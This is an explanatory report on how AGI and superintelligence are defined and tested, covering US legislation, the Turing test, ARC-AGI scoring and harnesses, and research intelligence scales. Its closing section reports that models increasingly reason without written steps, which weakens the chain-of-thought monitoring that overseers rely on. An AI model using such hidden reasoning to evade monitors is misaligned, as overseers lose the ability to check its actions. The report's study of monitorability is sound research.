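That matters because researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field, and Giella notes that AI companies also generally use it for something hypothetical. Six technology executives signed the order, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Yet Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has recently warned that people might be unable to keep control of superintelligence, and he meant the word in this established sense, not as a label for software such as spreadsheets.

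Agencies have mostly complied, though not consistently. The Department of Energy announced research awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed still used "AI". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Dickey expects that organisations will have to manage two vocabularies, with "SI" in federal material and "AI" in statutes, state laws and contracts. A small firm that uses software to sort job applications could easily conclude that the federal Super Intelligence Task Force's new compliance guidance does not apply to it.

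### The Hawley–Blumenthal definition

A year before the order, on 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has, or that someone could easily modify to have, three characteristics. The AI must work autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives. It must "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks". It must also be at least potentially able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

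This definition does separate systems, since the solver and the chess program clearly fail it. The agent may meet the autonomy requirement, in which case the result depends on the comparison with humans. That comparison leaves open most of what OpenAI's charter left open, such as which humans count. Unlike the charter, the bill refers to cognitive performance rather than economically valuable work, so the result doesn't change with wages or when employers replace their staff. But "match or exceed" is a low standard for superintelligence. A system that was only as good as people at most mental tasks, and met the other two conditions, would be superintelligent under the bill, while many researchers would call it AGI.

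The drafters evidently tried to prevent evasion. The bill includes AI that someone could easily modify to meet the definition, so a developer can't escape it by switching off a feature that anyone could switch on again. It is also hard to show that a system fails the self-modification condition, because a potential ability with plausible effects is enough. But a system must meet all three conditions, which leaves a serious gap. A system that surpassed every human at designing viruses and breaking into computers, but was mediocre at most other things, would not count as artificial superintelligence.

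Perhaps for this reason, the bill bases developers' duties on training compute rather than on the definition. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to submit them to a testing programme at the Department of Energy before release or pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would also have to watch for superintelligence and prepare options for the government, up to nationalisation. A vague standard can work for an official who advises Congress on how close a system is to human-level performance, because the official can give reasons and describe degrees, but a company facing a daily fine needs to know in advance whether the rule applies to it.

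The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, it lapses.

### What a new definition would have to decide

Executive Order 14434 gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to submit legislative language for a federal definition of Super Intelligence, including possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. The deadline was 28 November 2026. No proposal seems to have become public by early December, and on 6 December Giella was still using the borrowed definition to explain the term. The order requires Kratsios to submit the language but not necessarily to publish it, so an unpublished draft may exist.

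Kratsios could keep the words of section 9401(3) and change only the name. The definition would be as durable as before, but the law's new name for all AI would be a term that many members of Congress use for the most dangerous kind. On 23 September, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that advances in super intelligence (SI) offered great opportunities for growth and science. The same day, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence. A court would apply each law's definition, but voters and journalists mostly see only the word.

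He could also reserve the term for systems of exceptional ability. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, expects Congress to use it that way, for a leading language model that is "close to, or has reached, the high bar of super intelligence". This fits the ordinary meaning much better, but somebody would have to set the bar and measure how close a model is to it, and the definition would age like any other threshold of ability.

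A narrower term would also be risky in laws that were never about exceptional ability. Wiley thinks the changes could affect the 2020 act, the CHIPS and Science Act and the laws that authorise federal work on AI standards and research. If Congress limited those laws to exceptionally capable systems, a project that uses a modest neural network to spot disease in crops could lose its legal basis for funding.

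## Tests built on what ordinary people can do: the Turing test and ARC-AGI

The 2019 defence act counts a system as AI if it is "designed to think or act like a human", but includes no way to check whether the design worked. Researchers have proposed ways of checking since 1950, and two of the best known use ordinary people as the standard, not experts. A machine passes the Turing test if people mistake it for a person in conversation. ARC-AGI consists of puzzles and games that people can solve without training.

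### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He argued that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words, one would have to find it with an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's questions in typewritten messages. The man tries to pass for the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong about who was who as often as before. In most modern versions, a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

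Turing set no pass mark, but he predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

Turing also saw that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it needn't trouble us if a machine does play the game well. Failing the test therefore proves little about whether a machine can think. In one of his sample exchanges, a player asked to add 34957 and 70764 pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, when the correct sum is 105721. An instant, correct answer would have shown that the player was a machine.

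### The 2025 experiment

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) reported the first machines to pass the version of the test in which the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time. They recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each game, a judge exchanged text messages with both on a split screen for up to five minutes and then decided which was the human. The analysis covered 1,023 games.

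OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 played with two kinds of instructions. The basic kind told the model to convince the judge that it was human and gave it some background, such as recent news. The other kind added the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, mostly replies in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world. Judges also talked to GPT-4o, which had no persona, and to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

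| System | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA served as a control for inattentive judges. If the judges had guessed at random, every machine would have scored about 50%, and a model could have passed even if it was unconvincing. But the judges picked the real person over ELIZA in about three-quarters of games, so they could recognise a weak program.

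Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. That makes a small experiment easier to pass than a large one. Llama with a persona won 49 of its 108 games with students, or 45%, and passed. With the same percentage over 1,000 games, it would have been almost three standard errors below half and would have failed. GPT-4.5's result with a persona doesn't have this weakness, because judges chose it significantly more often than they chose the real person.

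*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed a Turing test in Finnish, although the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. The judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. These 36 games are too few to rule out that such judges would be right about two-thirds of the time in the long run.

Whether a model passes also depends on the pass mark. GPT-4.5 without a persona fooled judges in 36% of games, which is below a 50% pass mark but above the 30% that Turing predicted.

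### What passing showed

A model that passes the Turing test can stand in for a stranger in a five-minute text chat without the other person noticing. This matters for fraud and for jobs made up of short conversations, but it is much weaker evidence of intelligence, because judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's score without any change to the model. Jones and Bergen don't think it matters whether the model or the people who wrote the prompt deserve the credit, since a developer could train the persona into the model. They are right if the question is whether such systems can pass for people, but a score that depends so heavily on a page of instructions isn't much use to a regulator who wants to know what a model can do.

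The Turing test also penalises a machine for showing abilities that people lack, whereas most comparisons with humans merely fail to measure them. When judges decided that someone was human, one of their most reliable reasons was that the person didn't know something. A model that gets better at chemistry or arithmetic therefore gains nothing in this test unless it also learns to hide the improvement.

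The standard can also change over time, because judges compare their partners with their own idea of a machine. Some people picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI. As people's experience of chatbots changes, the same program could pass one year and fail another.

### Puzzles that are easy for people

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019, along with a theory of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule, such as filling each closed shape with blue, turns the first grid in every pair into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks require only basic notions such as objects and simple geometry, with no language or specialist knowledge. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report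 by the non-profit foundation that now runs the tests, describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores on version 1 stayed below 20% until 2024, then rose quickly, mainly because of models that reason at length before answering. Version 2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning, so a typical task took a person about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on version 1 and 95.8% on version 2.

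Some of this improvement may come from practice on similar puzzles. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) cites as evidence a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think converted numbers into colours using ARC's own colour code, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the code. A developer can get a model to write millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on them, so keeping the real test secret is no longer enough to protect it.

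Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. Only 25 of the games are public, and the designers deliberately made the private ones different.

### Counting actions

Version 3 compares the number of actions a system uses with the number people needed. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system takes a actions, its score is (h/a)², capped at 115%. The system scores zero on any level it doesn't complete. With a baseline of 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%.

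Later levels count for more, because level 2 has twice the weight of level 1, level 3 three times, and so on. Suppose that a system matches the human baseline on the first two levels of a five-level game, needs twice as many actions on the next two, and fails the last. Its score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 0.32

so it gets 32% although it completed four levels out of five. The foundation squares the ratio to penalise systems that try everything until something works. momom2, a forum user who criticised the method, objects that it punishes performance below the human level for no good reason and hides performance above it.

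The second part of that objection has turned out to matter, because a game's total can't exceed 100%, however few actions the system needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. A future model that needed a tenth of the actions people need would get the same final score, although the raw action counts would still show the difference.

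Counting actions is also only one way to measure efficiency. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system can reason for any length of time between actions without lowering its score. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one solved. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, so it was still far less efficient than a person when measured by money.

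### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At launch, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. After that, scores depended increasingly on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
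| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% (listed without naming the setup) |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports the standard scores for the two November models in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The second piece quotes ARC Prize.

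OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the setup affects scores so much. The official setup of July discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and its own short notes, but when the record grew too long, the setup dropped the oldest moves too. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long histories, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

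In September ARC Prize began to report results from both the standard setup and the adapted one. It keeps the standard setup because it gives every model the same minimal interface, and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should succeed under those conditions. The choice of setup can change the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup but apparently behind it on the adapted one. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for declaring the AGI era based on GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9%.

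The adapted setup seems fairer on this point for a comparison with humans, because a person playing a game remembers what she was thinking a moment ago. That argument doesn't justify giving a model strategies that people wrote for particular games. With software from researchers at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The 97.1% score mostly measured the researchers' understanding of the first game.

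### The people behind the baseline

Measurements of human performance also contain errors. For version 3, the foundation tested members of the public in San Francisco, with about ten people trying each game. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus a $5 bonus for solving a game regardless of how many actions they took, even though the score is based on the number of actions. The testers had no scratch pad or programming tools. The foundation discarded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort, which probably raised measured human performance.

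The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. The human baseline for each level is a number of actions, based only on people who completed that level. At launch it was the second-best player's number, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, and in April the foundation changed it to the median.

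From the published game logs, OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but momom2 independently estimated 40–80%. The launch comparison of 100% for humans with under 1% for AI was misleading because it compared what a group of people could do between them with a single model's average score. A comparison with the average tester would still have shown a very large gap in March. By July the choice of human baseline mattered, because GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3% is far from 100% but fairly close to 48%.

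Earlier versions had similar problems. The human figures for the private tasks of version 1 came from only two people, who scored 97% and 98%. For version 2, the foundation tested about 400 people. The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, says in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that the average person scored 66%, while the combined answers of five to ten people included a correct answer to every task. "Human level" on version 2 could therefore mean 66% or 100%.

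Suppose a model scores 85% on a test where crowd workers average 80% and experts average 90%. It is above human level if the test's makers measured human performance with crowd workers, and below it if they used experts. A safety rule that applies at "human level" would therefore cover the model only in the first case.

The makers could also raise the baseline without hiring anyone better. If five crowd workers answer each question and the majority decides, the group is right whenever at least three of them are. With each worker right 80% of the time and their mistakes independent, the probability is

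0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.94

and the human baseline is now 94%. In practice people tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. There is also chance: a score of 80% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

These problems affected the well-known results on SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks. The best systems of the time beat the human baseline on six of them. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined these results in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*. The human baseline was an average of the workers' scores on one task, but a majority vote on most. Where pay was disclosed, it ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. On one task, the human baseline came from 100 questions, while the systems answered all 3,245.

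Some of the answers in the official key were also wrong. For a question about how old an art collector was when he died, the key accepted "At the age of 81" but rejected "81". A system can learn such quirks from training data made in the same way, but a person who answers sensibly loses marks. Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence either that the systems were superhuman or that they weren't. Models have improved enormously since then, but that doesn't make the human baseline more accurate.

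Some remedies are simple. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, recommends that developers state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use.

### A test that its makers expect to replace

ARC Prize has always been open about planning to keep replacing the test. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target", and the foundation plans a new version roughly every year, partly because some private tasks may leak each time it sends them to a company's model.

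The other reason follows from how Chollet uses the test. As The Decoder reports, he argues that a true AGI would be able to solve any new task that ordinary people can solve without instructions. If so, a system that fails such a test isn't AGI, but one that passes may still fail another. The foundation took the same position when GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%, saying it was not claiming the model was AGI.

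The objection is that the designers choose tasks that current models fail, so every new version starts with a large gap between human and AI scores. The size of that gap doesn't measure how far AI is from human ability in general. But in April 2026, ARC Prize presented its human data as the "receipt" for its statement that AGI didn't exist yet. Anyone who took version 3 as the threshold for AGI then has reason to feel that the threshold has moved.

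Replacing each version of ARC-AGI with a new one is defensible as a research method. Version 1 registered the arrival of reasoning models when many other tests had already saturated, and each later version drew attention to something that models still did badly. Replacement works much less well when a contract uses the test as a trigger. A contract that refers to the latest version would let the foundation postpone the condition every year by releasing a new one. A contract that refers to a score of 100% on version 3 would have to specify the setup and the human baseline, and that threshold would then be as fixed as any other.

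The designers could also run out of tasks that ordinary people can do and AI can't. Version 1 of ARC-AGI lasted about five years, version 2 about a year, and version 3 less than six months before a model reached 99.9% on the adapted setup. For future tests, ARC Prize is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. Few members of the public could do either in a 90-minute session, so such tests would need either a different human comparison group or no human comparison at all.

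## Research scales of general intelligence, and the abilities they leave out

ARC-AGI measures how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar puzzles and games, which is one part of general ability. Rating a system as a whole requires choosing which abilities count, comparing the system with some group of people on each, and deciding how to combine the results. Two well-known human-referenced research scales do this. Google DeepMind's 2023 scale rates systems against percentiles of skilled adults. A scale published by a larger group in 2025 takes its abilities from the psychology of human intelligence and produces a score out of 100.

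### Percentiles of skilled adults

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, proposed a set of levels instead of a single threshold. They rate how well a system does a task compared with people (performance) and whether it does one task or a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills (generality).

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
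|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None |

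The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English essays are compared only with essays by people fluent in English. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks. Morris and colleagues put the chatbots of September 2023 at level 1. The chatbots had reached level 2 in writing short essays and simple code, but not in mathematics or factual accuracy.

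The levels explain some disagreements about whether AGI exists. Morris and colleagues think level 2 fits many older definitions of AGI, while the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to level 4. Two people could therefore agree on everything a level 3 system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

As in the charter, the word "most" is imprecise. Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or fix the share that a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. They want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, which makes gaming harder because a developer can't train a model on tasks that don't exist yet. But if a contract used level 3 as a trigger, somebody would have to choose the tasks, and that choice could decide whether a system reached the level.

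### Above the best human

Once a program outscores everyone in a human sample, its percentile is 100% and can't rise further, however much the program improves. For example, Stockfish 7 and Stockfish 14 are both at level 5, although Stockfish 14 would take about 91% of the points in a match between them.

The top of the scale is also hard to measure. If one skilled person in a thousand is better than a system, a random sample of 100 skilled people has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of including nobody better. The system would therefore usually appear to outperform all humans when it doesn't, and a tester could make that result more likely by recruiting fewer people.

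Morris and colleagues considered abilities that people lack, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. They reasoned that a system with such an ability outperforms all humans by definition, which puts it at level 5. But the scale doesn't distinguish degrees of such an ability. For example, an app that identifies bats from calls too high for people to hear would be at level 5 whether it named the right species 30% or 95% of the time, because no unaided person could do as well.

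### Ten abilities from psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which draws on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Most major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow the theory at least loosely.

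The list has ten broad abilities worth 10 points each, and a system with all 100 points counts as AGI. The table shows the scores Hendrycks and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
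| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed flights and a meeting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; recall facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
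| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Press a key as soon as a signal appears | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The theory describes how abilities correlate in people, and they may correlate differently in machines. A person who can do calculus can nearly always remember an address for a few hours, so an employer who needs both abilities rarely has to test memory. GPT-5, by contrast, got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories.

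*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts it as a strength against gaming that an existing theory fixed the list of abilities in advance. A developer can't drop the abilities its system lacks without openly changing the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues also specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and advise testers to reword questions in case a company has trained its model on them. But graders rely on judgement and may arrive at different scores, which is acceptable in research but would cause disputes if money depended on reaching 100.

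The scale has a ceiling by design, since Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to describe one well-educated person, not the combined skills of all well-educated people. GPT-5 had already reached the ceiling in mathematics. It also got only one point for reading speed, although a language model can read a novel much faster than any person. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define systems with some dangerous abilities, such as "Cyberwarfare AI", which can design and carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. They note that such systems could arrive before or after AGI. These definitions are mostly task-based, so a government worried about attacks on power grids would learn more from them than from the total score.

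### What an average can hide

Because the total is a sum, strong abilities can make up for a missing one. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero for long-term memory storage scores 90%, the same as a system with 9 out of 10 on all ten. But the first system would forget by Tuesday what a client told it on Monday, which would rule it out for many jobs that the second could do.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the arithmetic mean for this reason. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. B still gets 90%, but A gets zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also get zero, so the geometric mean shows no progress between them. A compromise is to average the square roots of the ten scores and then square the result, which gives A 81%, GPT-4 15% and GPT-5 49%. The theory of human intelligence doesn't determine which formula to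 use. The choice could affect regulation, since a rule that took effect at 85% would apply to A under the arithmetic mean but not under the other two formulas.

Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar example of a system that scores 90% but has a form of "amnesia", and they recommend reporting all ten scores. A rule could require a minimum score on each ability. That would stop high scores from offsetting low ones, but a developer could then stay below the threshold by leaving a single ability undeveloped. A system that surpassed every expert in biology and programming wouldn't count as AGI if its developer had never trained it to process sound.

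### DeepMind's cognitive framework

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties and reports a profile across them, with no total score. Eight faculties are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

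For each faculty, testers would measure what percentage of a human sample the system outperforms. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample on each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the sample's best score because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

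They also changed the comparison group to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whether or not they have a particular skill. If one adult in 20 can program, a system that is better than half of those who can is at the 50th percentile under the 2023 rule. Among all adults, it is at about the 97th or 98th, because the 95% who can't program also rank below it. Anyone writing a policy that refers to "DeepMind's 90th percentile" would therefore have to specify which DeepMind scale they mean.

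The framework is still mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and launched a public competition to create tests.

Burnell and colleagues admit that AI systems already have abilities that people don't, such as perceiving their surroundings with laser scanners, and that later versions of their framework will have to include these abilities. Their treatment of text shows the difficulty. People read with their eyes or fingers, while a language model takes in text directly. They include this ability and require an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. That is a reasonable minimum, but it doesn't measure how far a system exceeds it.

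### A definition without humans

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is an author of both DeepMind scales. Years earlier, he had helped to write a definition that doesn't mention people. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) described intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure, and rejected IQ as a model because it only places someone relative to a group. Some machines might be many orders of magnitude better than others, and the range of machine performance would keep changing as technology advanced.

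In their mathematical model, an agent sends actions to an environment, which sends back observations and a numerical reward. Almost any game or test fits this model. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. With biased coins, an intelligent agent would eventually notice the bias and change its guess.

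Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence Υ of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so an agent gains most from doing well in simple environments, but it must do well in many kinds to score highly.

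Nobody can compute Υ. There are infinitely many environments, and an agent's interaction with one of them may never end. K is hard to determine even for a single environment. Finding a 500-bit program for it proves that K is at most 500, but proving that no shorter program works would require running all the shorter ones. Some of those never stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which.

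The length of a program also depends on the programming language, which the theory calls the reference machine. Suppose only two environments exist, a maze and a card game. On one machine, the shortest programs take 3 bits for the maze and 5 for the card game, so the weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent P earns 0.8 in the maze and 0 in the card game, and agent Q earns 0.4 in the maze and 1 in the card game.

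P: 0.8/8 + 0/32 = 0.100

Q: 0.4/8 + 1/32 = 0.081

P is the more intelligent agent. On another machine, whose basic instructions happen to suit card games, the two lengths are swapped. P then scores 0.025 and Q scores 0.138, although neither agent has changed.

For any two general-purpose machines, the lengths differ by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one machine's language into the other's. But a translator of 100 bits allows the weight of an environment to change by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Hutter himself, with Jan Leike, showed in 2015 that universal intelligence is entirely subjective in this sense.

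Researchers can still approximate the Legg–Hutter measure. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) used a very simple programming language as the reference machine, generated random programs to serve as environments, and averaged the rewards that several learning algorithms earned. This works for small algorithms in tiny environments, but nobody has turned it into a practical rating for large language models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AI progress as a rise in an agent's Legg–Hutter score, but describes the score as hypothetical.

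### Chollet's case for a human scale

François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that general intelligence only makes sense relative to some range of tasks. He relied partly on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all problem-solving methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. A method that does better on some problems must do worse on others, so no system can be intelligent at everything.

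Human intelligence is specialised. People are good at navigating in two dimensions, worse in three and practically helpless in four. Chollet concluded that researchers should measure machines on the range of tasks that people can handle, because it is the only range for which we know what general intelligence looks like. He also objected to measuring skill alone, since a developer can give a machine skill at a task by supplying enough training data or hand-written knowledge.

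Legg and Hutter answer the theorems by giving simple environments more weight, instead of weighting all environments equally. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. Their answer therefore depends on the choice of weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that principle, the weights 2^(−K) are one of many possible choices, which also include giving more weight to the environments that matter to people.

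Chollet is therefore right that every scale of general intelligence depends on somebody's choice of tasks, and choosing human tasks at least has an obvious purpose. But his argument concerns *general* intelligence. Lawmakers dealing with cyberattacks don't need to rank systems by intelligence to ask whether one can shut down a power grid.

### Two kinds of anthropocentric bias

A human-referenced test may underrate a machine even within the human range. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) distinguishes two ways this happens. One, "auxiliary oversight", occurs when a model has an ability but fails the test for an unrelated reason, and the tester concludes that the model lacks it. The official setup for ARC-AGI-3, which discarded a model's earlier reasoning, is probably an example.

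"Mechanistic chauvinism" means dismissing a machine's success because its method isn't the human one, as some critics did when they put Deep Blue's victory down to brute force. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to it when they discuss "capability contortions", workarounds that they say create an illusion of general ability. Examples include feeding a model a very long text to make up for its lack of long-term memory, or letting it look facts up because it can't recall them reliably.

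Their reason is partly practical, since rereading everything is inefficient and doesn't work for tasks that take weeks. If so, a test that lasts weeks would expose the weakness without any rule about methods. Burnell and colleagues judge memory by results, testing how well a system keeps track of information, not how it stores it. But they still have to consider methods to some extent, because a system that searches the internet for the date of a battle isn't remembering it. They therefore want the people in the comparison group to have the same tools.

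Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside the model to find out whether something unrelated to the ability being tested caused a failure. They also warn against treating success as proof of the ability, because a model can be right for the wrong reasons.

### Reasoning without written steps

Ibrahim and Cheng's *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) lists five anthropomorphic assumptions that researchers make about language models, including that models have to reason in ordinary language. Many current models do write out their reasoning before they answer, and their developers rely on it. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), developers typically have one model check another's actions and written reasoning.

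Models can also solve problems without writing out any reasoning before the answer, much as people do mental arithmetic. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and co-authors, tested this ability in 14 models on 43 sets of questions. On questions that take people roughly three minutes, GPT-5.5 got about half right. That time had doubled about once a year since 2019, and at the same rate it would reach about 25 minutes by 2030. The human times assume a calculator, pencil and paper, so they don't show how long a person would need to do the same work mentally.

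According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, solved without written working mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take at most about six minutes. The questions and comparison group differ from those used by Ward and colleagues, so the figures don't continue their series.

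OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to the early stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Models that predict text better also reason better without written steps, and some changes to architecture also improve this reasoning. If this holds, the ability will probably keep growing even if nobody aims for it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report more generally that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

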